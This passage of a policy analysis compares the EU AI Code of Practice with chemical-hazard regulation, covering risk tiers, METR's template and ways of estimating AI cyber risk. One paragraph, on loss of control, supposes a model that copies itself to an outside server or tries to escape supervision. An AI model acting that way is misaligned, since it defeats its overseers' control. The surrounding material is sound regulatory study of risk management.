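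The Code is stricter than Seveso III on one point, because a provider must include the probability of harm, which a Seveso operator can leave out. The difference may be small in practice, since a provider can express its estimate in words such as "unlikely".

The two systems differ more in the authority's role. The French authorities compared a plant's scenarios with the state's grid and could refuse approval. Under the Code, the provider applies its own criteria. It gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith. The Code does not require the provider to wait for a response.

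The public also learns less under the Code. For an upper-tier site, anyone should be able to find a summary of the main types of accident scenario and the measures to control them, as well as what to do in an emergency. Providers of AI models publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

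Even so, the resemblance does not show that the drafters used Seveso as a model. Companies in other hazardous industries also have to write a reasoned case that an installation is safe. Ziosi and colleagues cite two 2025 proposals for managing AI risk that other researchers adapted from nuclear power and aviation, so the field was drawing on industrial methods from more than one source.

### Near misses and risk culture

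Both texts use the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Seveso operators need a system for reporting and investigating near misses, especially those in which a protective measure failed. Member states should also notify the Commission of near misses of particular technical interest. The EU's accident database contains 24 near misses from 2019 to 2022.

Under the Code by Samwald and colleagues, providers take near misses into account when identifying risks, and a near miss can be a reason to reassess the Framework or update the Model Report. But the Code does not separately require providers to report near misses to the AI Office. It mentions data on near misses only as an example of the patterns that a provider might include when reporting a serious incident. The AI Office could also learn of a near miss from an updated Model Report. The term "near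 miss" is also common in aviation and medicine, so its appearance in both texts is little evidence of a connection.

The rules for reporting actual harm are also similar in outline but different in detail. Both Seveso III and the Code require a report after a single death. Seveso III adds numerical triggers, such as an on-site accident that puts six people in hospital for at least 24 hours or causes €2 million of damage there. The Code instead sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health.

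The link is weakest for risk culture. The Code requires providers to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one: leaders who explain the Framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. The directive's list for the management system covers training, involving employees and subcontractors, and awareness of the need for continuous improvement, but does not use the word "culture". The Code's nearby rules on responsibility mention risk committees, a chief risk officer and internal auditors. Banks and other large companies have long used these arrangements, so corporate governance is a more plausible source than chemical safety, though this too is an inference.

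### The missing public limit

The Code has no counterpart to the Dutch limit, the French grid or the German distances. It also does not provide for an external emergency plan like the one public authorities prepare for an upper-tier site.

Some of the industrial rules would be hard to transfer to AI models. Individual risk depends on where a person is in relation to the plant, but people can use an AI model, or be harmed by its misuse, almost anywhere. Societal risk avoids this problem because it counts deaths regardless of place. A regulator could in principle apply a formula like the Dutch one to a model, if someone could estimate the frequencies.

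For chemical plants, analysts can draw on experience with thousands of similar installations. The European Commission counted 62 major accidents at Seveso sites from 2019 to 2022. There are about 11,000 such sites, so this is roughly 1.4 accidents per 1,000 sites a year, though the true rate is probably higher because some reports were still awaiting publication. The Commission also gave an average of 22 major accidents a year for the same period, apparently by including near misses, and its text and chart give different numbers of deaths. It credits the Seveso directive with helping to keep accidents rare, but Laurent and colleagues found that accidents had not decreased in number or severity.

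Accident counts alone cannot show whether a plant meets a limit of 1 in 10 million a year. If all 11,059 sites just met such a limit, Europe would expect one accident of that kind in about 900 years. Analysts instead work with the failures of ordinary parts, which happen often enough to count. Suppose that records show a certain type of hose tearing once in 1,000 years of use, and its shut-off valve failing to close 1 time in 100. If the wind blows towards housing 3 times in 10, the yearly probability of gas reaching the housing is:

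0.001 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.000003

This is the 3 in a million from the earlier example. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so its result would be too low if, say, one fire could destroy both the hose and the valve. Aviation, nuclear power and functional safety (the engineering of automatic protection systems) also have numerical targets.

AI providers have much less data on past failures. There are few advanced models, companies replace them quickly, and an attacker who finds a way around a safeguard can tell others how to do it. How often a safeguard failed last year may therefore be a poor predictor of how often it will fail next year.

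The lack of data helps to explain why the Code has no numerical limit, but not why it has no public limit of any kind. German authorities required particular technology and distances without calculating the probability of an accident. Differences in countries' histories and social values are the usual reason for leaving the limit to member states, but they do not justify leaving it to companies. This reason is also less persuasive for AI models than for chemical plants, because a provider can release the same model in every member state at once.

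## Risk tiers and how their definition changed between drafts

The second draft of the Code came closer than the final text to setting a public limit on risk. Providers were to place levels of risk on a common scale where possible, and to follow any AI Office guidance on which level was unacceptable. The final text contains neither rule and instead requires each provider to define its own risk tiers in terms of what its models can do.

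A risk tier is a defined level of a systemic risk. For cyber offence, a provider might put a model that can explain known attacks in the lowest tier and one that can break into well-defended networks without help in the highest. The provider then decides which safeguards a model needs in each tier. Tiers constrain a company only if an outsider can check which one a model has reached, and allow comparisons between companies only if they all measure the same thing.

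### Severity in the first draft

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) made tiers part of the Framework. A provider would list its model's dangerous capabilities, its "propensities" (how the model tends to behave) and other sources of risk, such as possible theft of the model. The provider would then sort these into "tiers of severity". At least one tier would have to mark the level at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

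The drafters attached open questions to this rule. They asked what the tiers should be and whether a standard or consensus was already forming. They also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since the AI Act defines risk by probability as well as severity. Severity tiers differ from risk tiers because an ability that could help someone kill thousands of people is severe even if hardly anyone is likely to misuse it.

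Grading the sources of risk separately could also have hidden dangerous combinations. A model that can find flaws in software may do little harm if it loses track of its task after a few minutes, but much more if it can work alone for days.

Under the first draft, the Framework would match each tier with safeguards that had to keep risks below the intolerable level, and the provider also had to describe how it would minimise risk "beyond that". The "conditional" cells of the French grid for chemical plants worked in a similar way. The third draft kept a weaker version, under which providers would "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate" once it was acceptable. The final text's commitment on safety mitigations requires only measures that make the risks acceptable. The provider's own criteria therefore matter more, because a provider that sets a lenient limit no longer has a separate duty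 under that commitment to reduce risk below it.

The idea of an intolerable level probably came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made voluntarily around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In their conclusion, the drafters listed these commitments among the international approaches they had considered. ISO/IEC Guide 51 also uses the term "tolerable risk", but the drafters mentioned standard-setting bodies only in general terms in their conclusion.

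### A common scale in the second draft

A month later, Measure 4.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced "tiers of severity" with "risk tiers". Providers would now define tiers for each systemic risk instead of for each source of risk. They could choose the unit for defining the tiers, and the draft suggested model capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, the expected scale and type of use, or a combination of these.

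For every identified risk, the draft required providers to define a tier they considered unacceptable, at least in the absence of safeguards, and to justify their choice. Where possible, providers would also define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". To do so, they would follow best practice, international approaches and any guidance from the AI Office, "including but not limited to the choice of unacceptable level of risk".

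This would have let the AI Office set a common limit without new legislation. It could have published guidance declaring a certain level of cyber risk unacceptable, and signatories would have had to use that level in their Frameworks. This was still weaker than the French grid, because the AI Office had no duty to publish anything and companies could decline to sign the Code.

Letting providers choose the unit was also in tension with asking them for a comparable scale. If one provider sets its threshold at a model that can take over a company's network without help, and another at expected damage of €500 million a year, nobody can tell which threshold is stricter without estimating how much damage the first kind of model would cause. The AI Office would probably have had to choose a unit before it could set a level.

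The second draft also contained preliminary "key performance indicators" for measuring how well a provider kept its commitments. For Measure 4.2, the indicator was the percentage of identified risks for which the provider had defined an unacceptable tier and explained how it chose that tier. The target was 100 percent. A provider that identified eight risks but did both for only six would have scored 75 percent.

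The indicator measured whether the tiers existed, not how strict they were. A provider that considered cyberattacks unacceptable only if they caused more than €1 trillion in damage could have scored 100 percent if it explained its choice. The AI Office would still have needed to read the explanation to see that the limit was far too high.

Under other indicators, the amount of work a provider had to do depended on the tier. At least 80 percent of the evaluations in a Model Report for the highest tier were supposed to be state-of-the-art, compared with 50 percent for lower tiers. Every six months, providers would repeat all the evaluations for the highest tier but only half of those for lower tiers. Model Reports also had to be more detailed for models in higher tiers, which would have given providers a reason to place their models in lower ones.

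### Acceptance criteria in the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) introduced a broader term, "pre-defined systemic risk acceptance criteria". Providers would set these criteria under Measure II.1.2. Under Commitment II.5, they would then compare the results of their risk analysis with the criteria to help decide whether to proceed. The stated purpose of this comparison was to keep safeguards proportionate to the risks.

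Tiers remained part of these criteria. According to the legal information service Lexis+, the draft asked providers to define how they would judge whether safeguards had made a risk acceptable, and to separate acceptable tiers from unacceptable ones. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, commented on the draft in *EU AI Act*. It welcomed Measure II.1.2 because the measure made the process behind release decisions more transparent.

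The new term is closer to the "risk criteria" of ISO 31000, which fits the drafters' stated wish to align with risk-management standards. Commitment II.5 does not mention a shared scale for providers.

The drafters also removed all the performance indicators. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version. They could do this because Article 56 of the AI Act calls for such indicators only "as appropriate".

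The final text keeps most of the 100 percent target for tiers as an ordinary duty, under which a provider must define tiers or other criteria for every systemic risk it identifies. It drops the figures that the AI Office could have compared across companies. The Office now has to compare written justifications, which takes more time and expertise.

### Capabilities in the final text

Measure 4.1 of the final text (Samwald et al.) requires "measurable" risk tiers that describe what a model can do. At least one tier must describe capabilities the model has not yet reached. A provider may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics to a tier, but cannot omit capabilities. It must also describe how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall systemic risk, and justify why this ensures that these risks are acceptable.

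| Text | Who defines the tier | Unit | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | The provider | Severity, applied to capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk | No common scale; the drafters ask whether a standard is forming |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The provider, following any AI Office guidance, including on the unacceptable level | The provider's choice, such as capabilities, scenarios or expected harm | A "fixed and comparable scale" where possible |
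| Third draft, March 2025 | The provider | None given in Commitment II.5 | No common scale in Commitment II.5 |
| Final text, July 2025 | The provider | Capabilities, with other metrics as optional additions | Tiers must be measurable, but need not match those of other providers |

The final text does not require providers to designate any tier as unacceptable. A model can reach a high tier and still pass if the provider's criteria allow it with certain safeguards. For example, a provider could decide that a model able to attack company networks is acceptable as long as the provider checks users' identities and monitors what they do. Reaching the tier then triggers the safeguards, and whether the risk is acceptable depends on how well they work. The second draft allowed the same approach, since its unacceptable tier could apply only without safeguards, but the provider still had to specify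 which level was unacceptable.

The requirement to define a tier not yet reached makes providers plan ahead. If a new model reaches the highest tier, the provider must define another above it and outline the safeguards that tier would need. Without this rule, a provider's models could pass every tier it had defined, leaving it with no plan for what came next. But the highest tier can keep moving up as models improve, and Measure 4.1 does not require the provider to name an ability that no safeguard could make acceptable.

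The drafters also narrowed the forecasts that go with the tiers. Under the second draft, a provider would have estimated when it expected to reach each remaining tier and described milestones to watch for. Under the final text, it only has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four that every signatory must assess, the provider can use other appropriate criteria. This exception is useful for large-scale illegal discrimination, which is not among the final text's four specified risks. It was on the second draft's compulsory list, where the drafters described it as a risk from model propensities. A model that rejects job applicants because of their ethnic origin has a harmful tendency rather than an advanced ability, so tiers based on increasing capability would describe the problem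 badly. A provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk could instead set a limit on, say, the difference in error rates between groups.

The AI Office still has some influence over the tiers. They must be "appropriate", so it can challenge one that a provider has set too high. Under a recital, the chapter is also to be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so the Office could still publish guidance on tiers. However, the final text omits the second draft's explicit reference to guidance on the unacceptable level.

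### Why capability became the required unit

Measure 4.1 does not explain the choice of capabilities, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most practical one is that a provider must decide whether a model is acceptable before it goes on the market, when it has not yet harmed anyone outside the company. At that point, testers can measure whether the model can find a software flaw, but they cannot observe how many criminals will later use that ability or how much damage they will do.

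The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to a model's capabilities, so a tier that ignored them would fit the definition poorly.

The Code used capabilities as triggers from the first draft. The first and second drafts gave the same example of an "if-then" requirement: if a provider finds that a model has capability X, it puts safeguards Y in place and tracks them with indicators Z. The final text removed only the indicators, which again suggests that the tiers came from AI companies' own safety policies.

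The drafters knew that a capability is only a proxy for harm. In the second draft, they wrote that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" and that a model can have a listed capability without posing a systemic risk. In all three drafts, they wanted to avoid the unnecessary use of "proxy terms or metrics", partly because companies can find ways around them. They could defend the final rule by arguing that capabilities are a necessary proxy, but that argument depends on how well anyone can estimate the harm directly.

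In major-hazard regulation, the closest parallel to capability tiers is the quantity of a dangerous substance that brings a site under the Seveso directive. European lawmakers used that quantity to decide which duties an operator has, and the Dutch and French authorities then judged the risk itself by other measures. Under the Code, a provider can use capability tiers both to decide which duties apply and to judge the risk.

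### What a capability leaves out

Two models with the same ability can pose very different risks. Suppose that each can help a criminal carry out a cyberattack that causes €1 billion in damage. One in 100,000 users would try this in a given year, and 1 attempt in 100 would succeed. The first provider gives access to 1,000 users, and the second to 10 million. The expected yearly damage is:

First model: 1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × €1 billion = €100,000

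Second model: 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × €1 billion = €1 billion

The second model's risk is 10,000 times higher, but both models would fall in the same tier if tiers described only capability. The gap would be wider if the first provider also screened its users. The second draft's list of factors that can affect risk included several that are not capabilities: the number of users, the number and willingness of bad actors, the ease of removing a model's safeguards, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

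The risk at a given tier can also change while the tier stays the same. A model that can exploit old security flaws becomes less dangerous if software companies use AI to repair most of them, and more dangerous if hospitals connect more equipment to the internet. A provider that never revised its tiers would miss both changes.

Loss of control is especially hard to describe by capability alone. A model might be able to copy itself to an outside server but show no tendency to do so, while a less capable model might try to escape supervision whenever it had the chance. Under the final text, a provider may include such tendencies in its tiers but does not have to.

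Capability tiers are also difficult to combine. A provider has to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. It could add expected deaths from cyberattacks to expected deaths from biological weapons, with some allowance for overlap, but there is no comparable way to add the ability to complete a one-day hacking task to the ability to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure.

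The required estimate of probability and severity partly makes up for this, because providers must consider it when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They can also include a risk estimate in the tier itself. But tiers defined only by capabilities can still satisfy Measure 4.1's rule on units, and providers have considerable freedom in how they connect those tiers to their estimates.

### A cyber-offence tier in METR's template

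METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for companies writing a Framework. The August 2025 version has one tier for cyber offence. A model reaches it if it could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts to do the same work.

METR turned this description into a test. A model meets the threshold if it can solve, "with 50% reliability", hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company would check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

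In an earlier version, based on the third draft, METR set the tier at attacks with the sophistication and scale of "nation-state cyber operations" and gave no number of hours. It gave example scenarios, such as a self-spreading program that causes $10 billion to $100 billion in damage, or an attack on the power grid that leaves large populations without electricity for more than a week. It also named two public benchmarks, but warned that there was no clear link between scores on them and the capacity for real-world harm. Testers had something to measure in the later version, though it gave readers less idea of what could go wrong.

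Testers can in principle measure whether a model reaches the eight-hour tier by collecting a set of challenges, recording how long human experts need for each, and having the model attempt them. The result will often be uncertain, because long challenges are expensive to create and to time. If a company has 25 challenges of about eight hours each and the model solves 12, its measured success rate is 48 percent, but with so few challenges its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 67 percent. The model falls just short of the tier, and one more success would have put it in, at 52 percent. A safety margin could allow for some of this error.

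Two companies could also apply the tier differently, because the template does not specify who counts as an expert. Suppose both test the same model on the same challenges, and it solves half of them. The first company times specialists who break into networks for a living, and their median time is six hours. The second times general security engineers, whose median is 12 hours. The first concludes that the model has not been shown to handle eight-hour work, while the second concludes that it has passed the threshold.

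The choice of challenges also matters, because a competition puzzle usually has a known solution and no defenders, whereas a real network may have staff who notice an intruder. The companies could also give the model different tools or amounts of computing power, and calculate its costs differently. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, which should narrow these differences, but it does not prescribe a common set of challenges or group of experts.

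The 50 percent figure is also not a natural boundary between safe and dangerous models, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may succeed with a much less reliable model. If attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, three attempts at 50 percent give about an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Twenty attempts at 10 percent give about the same chance. A model with a 10 percent success rate would be far below METR's threshold, but a patient criminal whose failed attempts went unnoticed could find it nearly as useful as a model that met the threshold.

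In November 2025 METR added a second cyber tier, for models that can solve challenges that take an expert 40 hours. At this tier, the company would protect the model against theft by sophisticated state-backed attackers, restrict its hacking abilities to highly vetted users, and by default not release its parameters publicly. The addition shows how a provider can comply with the rule about an unreached tier. Once a model passes the eight-hour mark, the company can use the 40-hour mark as the next one.

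METR defined its tiers differently for other risks. Its tier for chemical and biological weapons covers models that make it significantly more likely that non-experts could cause more than 100 deaths. To make this testable, METR pointed to three models whose developers had taken precautions because the models might have reached a similar level: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. METR presumes that a model with similar scores on biological benchmarks is in the tier unless later evidence shows otherwise. Companies that used the same reference models and benchmarks would probably reach similar results, even without agreeing on how likely an attack was.

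METR left the August tier for harmful manipulation blank and noted that the company should define a measurable one. That may be difficult, since the effect of a persuasive message depends on who receives it and what else they hear. A provider cannot use other criteria instead, because manipulation is one of the four specified risks for which the Code requires tiers.

METR warned that the template's safeguards might be insufficient and that it had not always explained how to measure a tier. In November it wrote that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore copy a tier that is based on capability, can be measured and has not yet been reached, and still lack a good argument that its model is safe. Measure 4.1 requires that argument separately.

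### The Oxford proposal for tiers based on expected harm

A month before the final text appeared, the AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) at the University of Oxford published a report of an expert meeting on standard risk tiers. AIGI (2025) argued that people have to decide how much risk they will accept when they define an "unacceptable" level. Tiers also simplify risk management by setting definite thresholds for stronger precautions. AIGI suggested that tiers for advanced AI could classify systems by the harm they might be expected to cause, with specific safeguards required at each level.

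This approach differs from the final text by using a common scale of expected harm for all providers and attaching specific safeguards to each tier. With a common scale, a provider with 10 million users could not place its model in the same tier as a similar model with 1,000 users merely because the two had the same capabilities. Outsiders could also compare the limits that different companies chose. Specifying safeguards for each tier would leave providers less room to decide that weak ones were enough.

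Placing a model in a tier would be difficult because the provider would first have to estimate the harm. In the example of the two models, the results depend on the assumption that 1 user in 100,000 would attempt an attack. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the expected damage would be 100 times higher. A company that wanted a lower tier could assume that fewer users would attempt an attack, but it would find it harder to dispute the result of a well-designed hacking test.

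Risks with the same expected harm can also differ in ways that matter to the public. A 1 in 10 chance of €1 billion in damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of €10 trillion both have an expected cost of €100 million. They would fall into the same tier, although the second could ruin a country. The Dutch guide value for societal risk avoided this by setting stricter limits for larger accidents. A regulator that adopted a common scale of expected harm would still have to decide whether to give extra weight to the largest disasters.

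## Estimating probability and severity

Besides defining capability tiers, a provider must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk it identifies. It can express these estimates in words, scores or numbers, so it may write "unlikely" and "high" in a table without defining them, and the AI Office would then have to interpret them.

### Measures 3.3 and 3.4

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which Samwald and colleagues define as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk might materialise. In one possible pathway for cyber offence, a criminal gets round a model's safeguards, writes a malicious program with the model's help, and uses it to lock a hospital out of its patient records. The provider builds on the scenarios it wrote when identifying the risk, using its test results and more general information such as incident databases,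 forecasts and expert interviews.

Under Measure 3.4, the provider uses this, along with what it has learned from serious incidents, to estimate the risk. It can express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, or in another "adequate" format. The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or semi-quantitative, which usually means a range of numbers such as 1 to 5 percent.

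These options are standard in industrial risk management. According to Ziosi and colleagues, IEC 31010, the catalogue of risk-assessment techniques, allows all three kinds of measure and includes the matrix among its methods. The drafters may have taken the list from IEC 31010, but the terms are so common that the shared wording is only weak evidence that they did.

Both measures call for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. This standard is hard to apply to risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), published 14 months after the Code, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. A provider could therefore defend very different methods, and the AI Office has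 no agreed standard for rejecting one.

The provider includes its estimates in the Model Report, along with the results of its risk modelling and its assumptions about how people will use the model. It also compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, so the AI Office can see how far the provider relies on its safeguards.

### A worked estimate

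All the figures in this example are invented. Criminals attempt 20 serious cyberattacks on European infrastructure each year. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success. In 10 percent of attempts, the attackers get past the safeguards and use the model, which raises their chance of success to 0.5 percent. Each successful attack causes €10 billion of damage.

The attackers use the model in 2 of the 20 attempts, and it adds 0.4 percentage points to their chance of success each time. The added expected damage is:

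20 × 0.10 × (0.005 − 0.001) × €10 billion = €80 million a year

This is an average. The model adds 0.008 successful attacks a year, or about one every 125 years, so it would add no damage in nearly every year and €10 billion in a very bad one.

The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody can measure well before release. If better safeguards meant that only 1 percent of attempts involved the model, the added damage would fall to €8 million. If every attacker got past the safeguards, it would be €800 million. A provider that knew all the other figures exactly, but could be wrong about this share by a factor of ten in either direction, could only place the added damage between those two amounts. If it was equally unsure about the damage per attack, the range would run from €800,000 to €8 billion.

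A tenfold change in an input does not always change the result tenfold. If the model raised the chance of success to 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the added damage would be €980 million, about 12 times as much, because the chance of success without the model would stay the same.

### The same risk in three formats

The Code gives three examples of how a provider might express an estimate. To put the invented risk into words, the provider has to set its own category boundaries, since the Code does not supply any. Suppose it calls a yearly probability below 0.1 percent "rare", 0.1 to 1 percent "unlikely" and 1 to 10 percent "possible". It calls the impact "high" if one event would cause €1 billion to €50 billion of damage. The model has about a 0.8 percent chance of leading to an additional successful attack in a given year.

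| Format | The Code's example | The invented risk | What the format leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | "moderate" | Whether the harm is likely but small, or unlikely but large |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high" | unlikely x high | The boundaries of each category, unless the provider states them |
| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage" | 0.1–1% a year x €1–50 billion | Where the risk lies within each range |

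A single rating such as "moderate" fits poorly with the duty to estimate both probability and severity, because it gives neither. The Code also allows a probability distribution but includes no example of one. Such a distribution could show, for example, a 99.2 percent chance of no added damage in a given year and a 0.8 percent chance of €10 billion in added damage.

The Code does not require providers to state probabilities over the same period or for the same kind of event. A harm with a probability of 1 in a billion per conversation sounds negligible, but a model that holds 10 billion conversations a year would cause about ten such harms annually. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) raises this problem for the Act's definition of risk and compares it to a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain, which people can understand in several ways.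 The article is about the Act's rules for AI systems, but the Code uses the same definition.

### Faults of risk matrices

Matrices are popular because people can fill them in quickly and read them at a glance, but they can mislead in several ways. For example, a single cell can contain very different risks. With the boundaries above, "unlikely x high" includes both a 0.1 percent chance of €1 billion in damage and a 1 percent chance of €50 billion. The expected damage is €1 million in the first case and €500 million in the second.

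A small increase in expected damage can also move a risk to a different cell when a much larger one does not. If the damage per attack in the worked example rose from €10 billion to €45 billion, the added expected damage would rise from €80 million to €360 million, but the risk would stay in the same cell. If the number of attempts rose from 20 to 26 instead, the added expected damage would rise only to €104 million, but the probability would pass 1 percent and the risk would move up to "possible".

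A matrix can even rank two risks in the wrong order. A 0.9 percent chance of €45 billion in damage is "unlikely x high", and a 1.1 percent chance of €1.1 billion is "possible x high". The second ranks higher, although the first has about 33 times the expected damage (€405 million against €12 million). A company that used the matrix to decide where to spend its safety budget would start with the smaller risk.

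A provider can also make a risk look smaller by dividing it up. If the 0.8 percent probability came from ten equally likely pathways and the provider assessed each separately, every pathway would have a probability of 0.08 percent and count as "rare", even though the model had not changed. The Code's requirement to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk should limit this, but a matrix has no rule for adding up its cells.

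Publishing the numerical boundaries would prevent two assessors from both writing "unlikely" when one means 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in 1,000. Each cell of the matrix would still cover a wide range, and the matrix could still rank two risks in the wrong order.

A matrix is still useful where analysts know only the rough size of a risk. It makes them consider probability as well as severity, without implying that they can distinguish a 0.8 percent chance from a 0.7 percent one. It is usually too coarse for a company choosing between two similar safeguards or an official comparing two providers.

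### The case for risk thresholds

In the months before drafting of the Code began, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued for judging risk more directly. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. An AI company might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack causing €10 billion in damage by more than half a percentage point. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

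The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern harm itself, whereas a capability is only a proxy for it. They also let a company compare dangers. If it measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths, it can see where an extra million euros would save more lives. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the result, that the risk is acceptable. The company can also choose the cheapest or most effective safeguards, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

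In the worked example, a safeguard that halved the number of attackers who got through would prevent €40 million of expected damage a year, which the provider could compare with the cost of the safeguard. A tier defined only by capability does not allow this comparison, because the model can do the same things whether or not the safeguard keeps criminals out.

Koessler and colleagues did not want companies to rely mainly on such estimates yet, because they considered them too unreliable. They recommended using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, and then basing decisions primarily on the capability threshold. Suppose the provider in the example accepts at most €100 million of added expected damage a year. If the other inputs stay the same, it reaches this limit when the model raises an attacker's chance of success to 0.6 percent:

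20 × 0.10 × (0.006 − 0.001) × €10 billion = €100 million

The provider would then look for a test result that corresponds to a 0.6 percent chance and use it as its capability threshold. The hard part is finding a test that reliably indicates that chance.

A company also has to choose a baseline to compare the risk with. In the example, the expected damage without the model is €200 million a year, and the model adds €80 million, or 40 percent. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is less clear whether the baseline should include the risk from AI models that already exist or that competitors will soon release. If every company counted its rivals' future models, each could justify acting recklessly because it expected the others to.

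The Code resembles this proposal in an important way, because it makes capability tiers compulsory for the four specified risks and gives the risk estimate a supporting role. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of the Code, so the paper is a plausible source of the idea. This is still an inference, because he worked on governance rather than risk assessment, the Code does not cite the paper, and AI companies were already using capability thresholds. The Code omits the proposal's central element, since it requires a provider to estimate the risk but not to set a limit in the same terms.

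### Attempts to produce the numbers

In 2025 several groups of researchers tried to make AI risk estimates more systematic. Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed a complete risk-management framework, one of two proposals adapted from nuclear power and aviation that Ziosi and colleagues cite. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study Campos also worked on, Murray, Quarks and colleagues draw on the framework to argue that a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it.

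Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, an industrial method that combines the probabilities of smaller failures, for use with AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through a structured list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could cause them. They then rate each risk on standard scales and record their assumptions.

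The method therefore uses guided judgements instead of failure records, and it produces probability bands. A provider could easily turn these bands into one of the Code's matrices, though wide bands would share some of the matrices' faults. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote their paper, and a thorough procedure can still produce inaccurate estimates.

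Murray and colleagues came closest to giving actual figures. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Each model estimates the expected yearly damage worldwide by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. One step might be getting into a network and another might be moving between its computers. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so modest help at each step compounds. If AI raised the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent at each of five steps, the chance for the whole attack would rise from about 3 to 8 percent.

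The researchers first estimated the damage without useful AI, using data from security companies, law enforcement and past cases. To estimate how much AI would add, they chose tasks from two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts how each part of the calculation would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because even one scenario required 50 estimates from each person. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates.

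For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. For all nine scenarios, a computer simulation then drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage.

With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in proportional terms for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was lower for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation given by the simulated experts was that the AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The researchers also found a technical cause, which was that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than those in the estimate without AI. This removed some of the highest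 values and lowered the average. AI that could solve every task in the two tests would raise the risk well above the 2025 level. Models have improved considerably since then, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to the risk from current models.

### How far the experts disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, while damage has no upper limit. They also disagreed more about quantities when the tasks were harder. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value without AI and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answers for every task, regardless of difficulty.

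In the combined human estimate, a few very high values raised the average risk so much that at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below it. A provider that reported the median would show a much smaller risk than one that reported the average, even if both used the same data.

In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. After the simulation combined the estimates, the increase in risk could be more than ten times larger with human experts than with simulated ones, so a provider's choice between them could change its result tenfold.

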